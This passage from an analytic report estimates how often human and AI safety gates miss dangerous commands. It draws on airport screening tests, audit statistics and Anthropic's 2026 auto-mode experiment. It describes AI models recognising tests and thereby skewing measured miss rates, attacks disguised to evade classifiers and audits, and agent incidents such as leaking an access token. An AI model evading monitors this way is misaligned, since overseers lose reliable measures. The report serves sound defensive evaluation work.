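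The inspector general's other tests make it unlikely that one round happened to catch TSA performing unusually badly. Tests of checked baggage in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment in between. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the same office, reports weaknesses in all four rounds of covert tests since 2014.

### When screeners know it is a test

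TSA also ran about 6,500 covert tests of its own each year. Local staff organised them and recruited people to carry the forbidden items. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and at most of them screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated how well screeners performed, and suspected that screeners often knew when a test was under way. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

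TSA then set up a permanent check in which teams from headquarters, whom local screeners were less likely to know, ran some of the same scenarios as the local teams. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods. In each period, checkpoint screeners detected a smaller share of the threats carried by headquarters teams, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit, possibly because baggage screeners usually do not see the tester.

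GAO's staff watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test the staff saw but failed many of those run from headquarters. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener explained that the local team hid its threats in the same bag every time.

More tests would not have solved this. GAO's data covered 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year, enough to keep the sampling error of an overall detection rate below one percentage point. But if screeners recognise the bag, that rate is a precise estimate of how well they do when they know they are being tested.

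TSA's inspection office, which runs a separate programme, had changed its methods in 2016 to prevent such leaks. It chooses airports at random, and specialists at headquarters build every fake device and hide it the same way each time. Testers have a detailed cover story for their journey. The airport's security director hears about the test just before it starts. The team tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because word spreads quickly among screeners. It also discards a result if the officer has met the same item in an earlier test. It has to write down such rules before testing begins so that nobody can make them up later to remove awkward results.

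An AI company that tests its human reviewers needs similar precautions. If a reviewer posts a strange command in the team's chat and a manager replies that it was a drill, everyone else now knows what to look for.

### Fake weapons on the X-ray screen

Threat image projection avoids the problem of recognisable testers because nobody has to carry anything. The software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener should spot it and call for a search. This happens during normal work, so a supervisor can collect many results for each screener. Anyone who spots less than a target percentage of these images in a month has to take extra training.

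A projected gun tests only whether the person at the screen notices it. It doesn't test whether a colleague would find a real gun in the bag, or whether the body scanner works. If screeners spot 90% of guns and searches find 90% of those, the checkpoint catches 81%, although the projection score is 90%.

The score also depends on which pictures are in the library. TSA may replace pictures that screeners nearly always spot with harder ones, and it reviews pictures they often miss in case these are unrealistically difficult. Suppose screeners miss 5% of one half of the library and 15% of the other, for 10% overall. If TSA replaces the easy half with pictures as hard as the rest, the miss rate rises to 15%, though the screeners are no worse. Such scores are useful for comparing screeners who see the same pictures. They could be used to estimate a pfd only if the library resembled the weapons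 people really try to bring through.

Missing results can also distort estimates of how often the gate fails. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports sent no projection results to the national database in fiscal year 2013. TSA had switched the software off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because it was incompatible with them, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. An operator that plants threats should therefore check that every planned test took place and count how many threats the gate stopped.

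### People miss more when threats are rare

Planting threats also changes the conditions of the work, because it makes targets more common. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect also occurs among professionals, including radiologists and TSA officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

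People who rarely see a target become less willing to say that one is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that correct detections and false alarms both fall, and that people decide sooner that an image is clear. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Someone who approves commands all day could similarly come to need stronger grounds to refuse and read less of each command.

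A test with many planted threats can therefore make a human gate look better than it normally is. Suppose a company tests its reviewers for one week a year and makes half of that week's cases dangerous. If the reviewers perform like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they miss 7% of the threats that week and 30% in the other 51 weeks, when only 1% of cases are dangerous. Their average weekly miss rate over the year is 29.6%, more than four times the test result.

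If planting never stops, the tests no longer make the gate look better than it is. When real threats make up one case in 100,000 and planted ones make up one in 100, reviewers always face a threat rate of about 1%. As long as the two kinds look alike, the miss rate for planted threats should hold for real ones. The tests are then part of the safeguard. If the company stops planting threats to save money, the reviewers' miss rate may rise, and there will be no new test results to show it.

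The evidence that planting improves detection is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among mammograms did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Real targets may also be rarer than most experiments can imitate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

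### One dangerous command per session

In 2026, Anthropic used a planted threat to compare human approval of an AI agent's commands with auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a purpose-built environment for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

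People refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed.

These four numbers determine the full table. People refused 143 commands, six of which auto mode allowed, so both stopped the other 137. Subtracting 800 from 937 also gives 137, so the published counts are consistent. That leaves 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 commands that neither stopped.

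| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these commands, the human gate had a pfd of 86.4%, while auto mode's was 11.0%, just above the upper limit of SIL 1. Both judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. They disagreed 806 times, and auto mode was right in 800 of them.

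The testers did somewhat better than chance. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. Refusing at random at that rate would have stopped about 32 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 143. But they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the ordinary 3%. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

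The low-prevalence effect would predict this decline, since dozens of harmless prompts came before the dangerous one. Boredom or tiredness could also produce it, or the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps because they worked fast and approved everything. Random placement of the dangerous prompt would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic's article does not say whether the vendor used it. The 13.6% figure is an average over sessions of different lengths, so the rate for a programmer who approves commands all day may be closer to 5%.

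### How far the experiment carries over

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against bias, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a replication.

The setting could have made the testers either less or more careful. A dangerous command could not damage their own work, so they had less reason to read the prompts than someone with a real database at stake. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Their failure on single commands also does not show that people are poor at every kind of review. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, though many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger.

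In real use, many commands never reach a person. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The experiment showed every dangerous command to a person, so it measured m for the human gate but not U. If a quarter of demands bypassed the human gate and people missed 86.4% of the rest, the pfd would be about 90%.

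For auto mode, the main weakness is that the planted commands were "clearly dangerous" and each replaced a prompt in a session about something else. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request should catch such commands easily. Auto mode did worse on actions that were connected to the request but went beyond it, missing 17% in Anthropic's March tests and 81% in Ji and colleagues' study.

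Some dangerous commands look routine. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. If the download program is malicious, it can steal all the data it can reach. An obviously dangerous planted command provides no evidence about whether the gate would catch a command like that.

The number 1,053 also means different things for the two gates. It is a sample of 1,053 people, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands they saw. If they saw only 20, and auto mode always gave the same verdict on each, its result would be equivalent to about two misses in 20, with a 95% interval of 1% to 32%. If all 1,053 commands were different, the interval would be about 9% to 13%.

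In Anthropic's data from real sessions, auto mode also did better than manual approval, but by less than in the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a ratio of 2.6. In the experiment, people missed nearly eight times as many commands as auto mode did. The two ratios need not match, because the real figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of demands, and people may choose auto mode for different work. The session data support the conclusion that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but not a pfd of 11%.

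### What to plant, and how often

A planted threat has to be realistic, which is easiest if it starts from a real incident. An operator could take an action that once caused damage, change the names, and insert it into a similar session. The surrounding work matters as much as the command, because a gate judges a command, such as a deletion, partly by what the user asked for. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it inserted its synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, probably for this reason.

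The planted threats also have to cover the demand profile. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 described 20 attacks that could pass through the faster lanes for passengers it considers low-risk. Of the 30 scenarios that its local and headquarters teams used the following year, only one involved those lanes. Staff chose scenarios mainly by professional judgement, looking for procedures that screeners often got wrong. That is sensible for training, but it gives an estimate of pfd with almost no evidence about a route that attackers might prefer.

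A simple remedy is to plant a fixed number of each kind of threat and weight the results afterwards. Suppose a company expects 70% of real threats to be destructive commands, 20% data leaks and 10% excessive permissions. It could plant 100 of each and weight the results by those percentages.

| Kind of demand | Expected share | Missed in the test | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 70% | 5 of 100 | 3.5% |
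| Data leak | 20% | 10 of 100 | 2.0% |
| Excessive permission | 10% | 60 of 100 | 6.0% |
| All | 100% | | 11.5% |

The company would have reported 5% if it had planted only destructive commands, or 25% if it had pooled all 300. The shares are guesses unless the company has a record of its real demands, so it should publish the separate rates and let readers apply other weights. Weighting also can't account for kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

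Running many tests is easy with a model and difficult with people. A developer can run thousands of planted commands through a classifier in a day. With people, planting threats more often raises their prevalence, which changes what the test measures. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 prompts a day and the company wants planted threats to stay at 1%. That allows two a day, so 300 of them take one reviewer 150 working days, or ten reviewers 15 days. Anthropic avoided this problem by using over a thousand people once each, which also prevented anyone from learning from an earlier planted command.

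The tester has to measure any gate's false blocks at the same time as its catch rate, because a gate that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands in Anthropic's study. People also raise alarms more readily when threats are frequent, so a better catch rate may come partly from more false alarms. The tester can measure the rate of false blocks on the harmless cases around the planted ones.

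Finding out why a threat got through is a separate job from measuring how often it happens. TSA's testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or a failure to treat a procedure as important. In most of the failures GAO's staff watched, the testers chose the same cause, explaining that they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. A miss rate is still valid if the recorded causes are wrong, but whoever tries to fix the gate may train people for the wrong problem. Fixes can also take a long time. Of nine weaknesses that TSA's inspection office had submitted for repair since 2015, none had been formally resolved by September 2018.

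### Gates that may recognise a test

Using a model as the gatekeeper removes some of these difficulties. A model does not hear about planted threats from colleagues, and if each session starts afresh, it cannot use a planted command in one session to anticipate another in the next. The flat block rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that long runs of harmless commands do not make auto mode less likely to block a threat. Several planted threats in the same session could still affect one another, because auto mode's classifier reads the agent's earlier commands.

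Secrecy then mostly means keeping the planted threats from the developer. A company that has seen the test cases can adjust the gate until it stops them. Apollo Research therefore split its attacks into two sets, showed Anthropic the successful attacks from one, and kept the other hidden. After Anthropic strengthened the gate, auto mode stopped about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously stopped.

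Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The hidden set is the better guide to new attacks of the same kind. If auto mode had originally missed 12% of that set too, its miss rate there would have fallen to about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from learning the known examples.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. In 2025, researchers and AI developers reported that leading models could often tell test conversations from real use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Work published in 2026 described the same ability in newer models. Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions or act as agents. A classifier that sees only a few messages and a command has fewer clues, but an invented company name or a database called "test" might be enough to identify a test.

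The effect on a miss rate is simple to calculate if the model blocks every planted threat it recognises. Let r be the share it recognises, and m its miss rate on real demands. Then

measured miss rate = (1 − r)m

If the measured rate is 11%, m is 11% when the model recognises none of the tests and 22% when it recognises half. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that recognises a command as part of a test may allow it on the grounds that it will do no harm.

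Nobody can determine r from the results, but a tester can look for warning signs. One check is to mix planted cases with real ones and ask another model to pick out the planted ones. If it does much better than chance, the gate may also be able to tell them apart, and the planted cases need more work. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the gate can't tell them apart, since the gate may notice something the other model overlooked. The tester can also give the gate the same planted commands again, changing only the names and surroundings to make them more realistic. If the miss rate changes noticeably, the earlier figure partly reflected how the test looked.

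## How can the dangerous cases that got through be estimated?

Planted threats show how often a gate misses cases that a tester made up. They don't show how many real demands it has missed, and neither does its log, even if somebody has correctly labelled every block. If D is the number of demands and p is the pfd, the log gives only their combination:

correct blocks = D(1 − p)

A log with 90 correct blocks could come from 100 demands and a pfd of 10%, which means 10 misses, or from 900 demands and a pfd of 90%, which means 810. A longer log doesn't help, because 900 correct blocks fit 1,000 demands at 10% just as well as 9,000 at 90%. In statistical terms, the number of demands (D) and the pfd (p) are not identifiable from such data.

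A planted test can supply a value for p. If the gate missed 17% of planted threats, 90 correct blocks suggest about 108 demands, including 18 misses. But if real attackers disguise their requests better and the gate misses half of them, there were 180 demands, including 90 misses. To find out which estimate is closer, somebody has to look for real misses among the cases that passed.

### Auditing a random sample

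In the earlier example of a million actions, the roughly 996,000 passed actions include 17 misses. If an operator draws 10,000 of the passed actions at random and has experts judge them, the sample has an 84% chance of containing no misses. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with up to about 300 misses among all the passed actions. With 83 correct blocks, the pfd could then be as high as 78%.

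The operator would need to audit about 161,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 17. The rule of three gives a higher figure, about 175,000, because it doesn't account for the sample being a noticeable share of the traffic. At a minute per action, the audits would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

Once an audit does find misses, the operator can scale them up. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, work out the estimate for disease surveillance in which one source records only confirmed cases and a random sample supplements it. They use it to count breast cancer recurrences around Atlanta, adding the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to the recurrences that doctors had already reported. For a gate, the formula becomes

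demands ≈ correct blocks + misses found × (passed actions / passed actions audited)

If the operator audits a tenth of the passed actions and finds two misses, it should estimate 20 misses among 103 demands, a pfd of 19%. Because the audit found only two misses, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 3% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that auditors make no mistakes, but even rare mistakes matter because nearly every passed action is harmless. If auditors wrongly call one harmless action in 10,000 dangerous, they will add about ten false misses to the two real ones. Scaling up turns these into 100 extra misses and raises the estimated pfd from 19% to 59%. A second expert should recheck every apparent miss, which takes little work when there are only a dozen. Rechecking doesn't recover the real misses that the first auditor overlooked. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate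 Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the method to tests with known error rates, which could correct for both kinds of mistake.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample only after voluntary testing has ended, so that being selected can't affect who volunteers. A company that audits human reviewers should likewise choose which actions to audit only after the reviewers have made their decisions.

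### Rechecks at the border

Border agencies already run audits of this kind. The Australian National Audit Office notes that seizures generally come from mail that staff have screened, so agencies need another way to monitor the rest. Australia's agriculture department uses "leakage surveys", in which officers recheck a sample of travellers and mail on the way out.

In January 2020, officers at ten airports detected 2,981 travellers breaking the biosecurity rules, according to the Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Efficacy and adequacy of department’s X-ray scanning and detector dog screening techniques* (2022). The department estimated from its surveys that between 39,134 and 90,494 more had got through, which implies a pfd of 93% to 97%. This range is wider than necessary because the department added the ten airports' lower limits together and did the same with their upper limits. If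 the surveys were independent, a 95% interval for the total would be roughly 53,000 to 76,000.

The estimate could also be too high because, as the Inspector-General suggests, officers may have concentrated on higher-risk travellers instead of choosing at random. Scaling up their results would then exaggerate the number of misses.

The surveys also found that up to 80% of the undetected travellers had declared nothing, matched no risk profile and walked straight out, while less than 1% had passed a manual inspection. In terms of the earlier formula, most of the pfd came from U, the share of demands that the screening never examined. The pattern is similar for the largest class of mail. Sydney screened about 24% of it between January 2018 and June 2020 and caught an estimated 18% of the prohibited items, while Melbourne screened 55% and caught 54%.

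In December 2020, the department replaced its monthly reports, which had included estimates of undetected travellers, with dashboards that focused on screening activity. The Inspector-General urged it to bring the estimates back, because activity figures alone cannot show how much risk screening removes.

New Zealand runs similar surveys. In one, officers rechecked more than 8,000 air passengers and found that 98.94% carried no medium- or high-risk goods, according to Scoop's *Passenger biosecurity keeping out high-risk goods* (2012). The figure for 2019 was 98.95%, against a target of 98.5% (KVH's *Passenger compliance is up, risk is down* (2021)). These are shares of all passengers, so they don't give a pfd unless the agency also reports how many passengers it caught with such goods.

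A sample of 8,000 people was large enough for the New Zealand survey because about 85 of them were carrying such goods. Misses in the million-action example are more than 600 times rarer than that. An operator with a common problem, such as scam messages, could follow the border agencies' method quite closely, but for rare demands a simple random audit is probably too expensive.

An auditor also has to look closely enough at each sampled case to notice a danger the gate missed. The Australian department fully unpacks a very small random sample of sea containers to check declarations and risk assessments, according to the Inspector-General of Biosecurity. An auditor of an AI gate would similarly read the whole session and open the files a command would touch.

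### Looking where misses are more likely

An operator can find more misses with the same effort by auditing suspicious cases more often. In auto mode, the second stage releases most of the actions that the fast filter flags, and these released actions are an obvious place to start. At the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, the passed actions in the million-action example would divide as follows.

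| Passed actions | Number | Expected misses | Frequency of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the fast filter, then released | 81,000 | 10 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Allowed by the fast filter | 915,000 | 7 | 1 in 130,000 |

Auditing about 21,000 released actions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Getting the same chance would take 161,000 audits if they were drawn from all passed actions.

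To estimate the total, the operator weights each miss it finds by 1 divided by the chance that the audit would select that action, then adds up the weights. If it audits a quarter of the released actions and 1% of the others, a miss counts as four among the released actions and 100 among the others. The estimate is right on average as long as every passed action had some chance of being selected.

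But this audit has a 93% chance of finding none of the seven misses that the fast filter allowed. The operator would estimate that there were none, although the result would be consistent with up to about 300. The 29,000 or so audits would have found some real misses, which would help repair the gate, but the upper limit on the pfd would hardly have changed.

Attackers make this worse by disguising their requests. A request that fools the classifier gets a low score, so an audit guided by that score will rarely select it. A separately built model may score such requests higher, so the operator can use it to choose what to audit. The operator still needs to audit a random sample of the cases that both models score as safe.

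### Correcting for cases nobody checked

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually have a biopsy, but most patients with a normal result don't, so disease that the test missed often goes undiscovered. This is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is.

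Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan misses only five of the 55 cancers, or 9%.

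A correction devised by Begg and Greenes applies the results for the checked patients to the unchecked ones:

cancers with an abnormal scan ≈ 100 × 50/75 = 67

cancers with a normal scan ≈ 400 × 5/40 = 50

The corrected miss rate is 50 in 117, or 43%. For a gate, blocked cases correspond to abnormal scans and passed cases to normal ones. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to several screening tests, which could help an operator whose traffic goes through more than one classifier.

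The correction works only if nothing except the test result influenced who had a biopsy. If the 40 patients who had a biopsy despite normal scans did so because they felt ill, they were probably more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and 43% is too high. Similarly, if an operator checks passed actions mainly when users complain, it can't treat the checked actions as typical of the rest.

Cronin and Vickers also show how much the answer depends on a few cases.

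| Cancers found in the 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

A published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, meaning no misses, but only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination. One missed case among those 122 would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

When an audit finds no misses, an upper bound is more informative than an estimate of zero. If 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans found no cancers, the cancer rate among such patients could still be about 7%. At that rate, the scans would have missed 29 of 96 cancers, or 30%.

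The blocked and passed requests also have to be checked equally well. An AI company might have experts check the blocked requests and use a cheap model to check the passed ones, which are far more numerous. If the model misses dangerous requests that an expert would recognise, the estimated pfd will be too low.

### What flagged sessions can show

Verification bias also affects Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Harm counted as serious if it was graded 7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

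The harm rate across all sessions also depends on how often the monitoring flags a session and how much harm it overlooks:

harm rate = share flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions + share unflagged × harm rate among unflagged sessions

Suppose the monitoring flags 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of those in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions last longer and contain more actions. Sessions with flagged harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. The order reverses in this way whenever the monitoring flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

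The comparison shows that serious harm still occurs in both modes. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7. If the monitoring works equally well in both modes and flags similar shares of sessions, auto mode is probably safer. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in the same way would show how much harm the monitoring missed.

### Comparing two detectors

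Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and an operator can do the same with two detectors that examine the same traffic. If the first finds n₁ demands, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, then the second detector found m/n₁ of the demands on the first list. If it finds the same share of all demands,

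total demands ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the usual conditions: the population does not change between catches, every member is equally likely to be caught, the two catches are independent, and the lists are matched without error. For AI safeguards, false alarms must also be removed from both lists first. The two detectors will often raise false alarms about different cases, which adds to n₁ and n₂ but not to m and so inflates the estimate.

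Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted commands can test the method because the true total is known. People refused 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937, including 137 that people also refused. The estimated total is therefore 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 commands. At least one gate caught 943 commands, so the method implies that both missed 35, but they actually missed 110. An approximate 95% interval for the total, about 950 to 1,010, excludes the true figure.

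The error arises because the two lists aren't independent. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that people refused but only 88% of those they approved, probably because some commands look more alarming than others to both people and models. This positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) note a similar problem in cancer registries, where severe cases are more likely to appear in both death certificates and hospital records.

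For auto mode, the method gives a pfd of 4.2% instead of the true 11.0%, because in effect it uses only the 143 commands that people refused, of which auto mode missed six. Anthropic's 17% for real overeager actions may also be too low, because it comes only from actions that people noticed.

Sun and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a range for the dependence. They measure it with an odds ratio, here the odds that auto mode blocks a command that a person refused, divided by the odds that it blocks one that a person approved. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. Then

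missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

For the planted commands, the number that both gates missed is 35 times the odds ratio. An assessor who thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 5 should conclude that both gates missed between 35 and 175 commands, and that auto mode's pfd is between about 4% and 16%. The actual odds ratio was 3.1. An operator can't calculate it from the real detections, but could measure it with planted threats and use a range around that value for real traffic.

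*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third lets researchers assess the dependence between the other two. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) points out that the usual model for several lists still needs an assumption about the most complex form of dependence, which involves all the lists together. The main alternative is to compare similar cases, which assumes that every feature affecting detection has been measured. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI detectors. If three language models all overlook the same disguise, requests that use it won't appear on any of their lists.

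A random audit avoids this dependence because the auditors read cases picked at random, but they have to read many of them.

### Misses that come to light later

Some misses become known weeks or years later. A customer may discover lost data, a researcher may claim a bounty for reporting a weakness, or investigators may trace an attack to an account. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent's upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to change the structure of a production database.

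Recent periods look better than they were because reports about them are still arriving. Suppose an operator knows from older incidents that 40% of reports arrive within a month and 80% within six months. If it has four reports of misses from last month and eight from a month half a year ago, it should expect each month's total to reach ten eventually, even though last month's raw count is half the earlier one. This correction assumes that people continue to report at the same pace, which may not be true after a new bounty or a widely publicised attack.

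Most misses may never lead to a report. If people report only one in five, ten reports represent 50 misses. An operator can't work out that share from the reports alone, but could estimate it by auditing a random sample of cases from a past month and comparing the result with that month's reports. It should do this separately for each hazard, because people notice destruction more readily than theft.

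Each source of reports also has its own bias. Higher bounties bring in more reports. A researcher's successful attack reveals a weakness, but it doesn't belong in the count of misses because it isn't a real demand on the safeguard. Threat intelligence (information about known attackers from other companies or governments) can reveal accounts that no filter blocked, but it mostly concerns groups that somebody already suspects.

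One report can also lead investigators to other misses. If they search stored traffic for the same trick and find 30 more, the operator should add these to its total but not multiply them by five, because the one-in-five reporting rate doesn't apply to misses found by a deliberate search.

Confirmed misses set a lower limit on the pfd for the period, even without a reporting rate. In the million-action example, five confirmed misses and 83 correct blocks would mean a pfd of at least 5.7%. If a random audit of 100,000 passed actions found no misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 25%.

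## Can the failure probabilities of several safeguards be multiplied?

If an operator puts a second safeguard behind the first and each misses 10% of demands, multiplying the two figures gives a combined pfd of 1%. The 1% figure is correct only if the second safeguard also misses 10% of the demands that got past the first, but those are probably harder than average.

### How plant engineers multiply

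Process engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis, which HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes. They multiply how often a hazard arises by the pfd of each layer to estimate how often an accident will happen with all the layers in place, then compare that frequency with a target. Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards, operators fail to respond to the alarm 10% of the time, and an automatic shutdown fails 1% of the time. A spill should then happen once in 10,000 years.

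The calculation requires independent layers. If a faulty level sensor causes the overfilling and also feeds the alarm, the alarm will never sound when it should. Its probability of failure on demand is then 100%, and we would expect a spill once in 1,000 years.

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) lets engineers combine a SIL 2 system with a SIL 1 system to meet a SIL 3 requirement. The highest failure probabilities allowed at those two levels, 1% and 10%, multiply to 0.1%, the highest allowed at SIL 3. But engineers must also check that the layers are unlikely to fail together, for example by asking whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug a sensor. They can't assume a probability of failure on demand below 10% for the plant's ordinary control system unless it meets the standard itself. A fault in that system may also be what caused the demand.

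A failure that disables several layers at once is called a common-cause failure. Engineers often describe it with a beta-factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) gives beta-factors based on operating experience. If two valves each fail on 2% of demands and the beta-factor is 10%, both fail on at least 0.2% of demands, five times the 0.04% obtained by multiplying their failure probabilities.

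Two AI filters can share a cause of failure in the same way. Suppose both run on the same servers, which are down 1% of the time, and requests go through unfiltered during an outage. Suppose also that each filter independently misses 1% of demands when it is on. Each then has a pfd of about 2%, and multiplying the two gives 0.04%. The actual probability that both fail is just over 1%, because every outage switches off both filters.

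### Hard cases are hard for both

Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing any equipment. Suppose 800 of 1,000 demands are easy and 200 are hard. Two filters each miss 5% of the easy demands and 30% of the hard ones. Within each group, a miss by one filter doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

| | Demands | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 2 |
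| Hard | 200 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |

Multiplying the two filters' failure probabilities predicts that ten demands will get past both, but 20 do. Of the demands that get past the first filter, 60% are hard, compared with 20% of all demands, so the second filter receives a harder mix.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random,

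chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the example, the average is 10% and the variance is 1%, which gives a 2% chance that both programs fail. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero. Teams that are kept apart and work independently can therefore still write programs that don't fail independently.

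The same formula applies to valves, with time in place of difficulty. The valve that seizes once in 25 years and is tested yearly has a PFDavg of 2%. If a crew tests two such valves on the same day, they are out of action together 0.053% of the time, more than the 0.04% that multiplying gives. This is true even if neither valve affects the other, because both are most likely to have seized just before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers the figure to 0.033%, which is less than multiplying gives.

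Programs developed by different methods can fail together less often than independence would predict. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to such programs by replacing the variance with a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. Suppose one filter misses 2% of attacks in English and 18% in other languages, while another does the reverse. If demands divide equally between the two kinds and the filters fail independently within each kind, each filter has a pfd of 10%, but only 0.36% of demands get past both, compared with the 1% that multiplying their pfds would give.

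In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) doubt that developers could be certain they had made a particular pair of channels fail independently. In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) calls the evidence against assuming independence "overwhelming", even for software bought from different vendors. The case for assuming independence seems even weaker for AI filters, since many learn from similar text and examples of attacks.

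### A person and a model judging the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted commands, a person and auto mode judged the same commands, which allows a direct check of whether their failure rates can be multiplied. People missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed the same 9.5%, or about 100 commands. Both missed the same 110, or 10.4%.

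Multiplying the miss rates looks nearly right here only because people missed so much. At most 116 commands could get past both gates, because auto mode missed only 116. The actual number could therefore be at most 16 above the prediction, and it was ten above.

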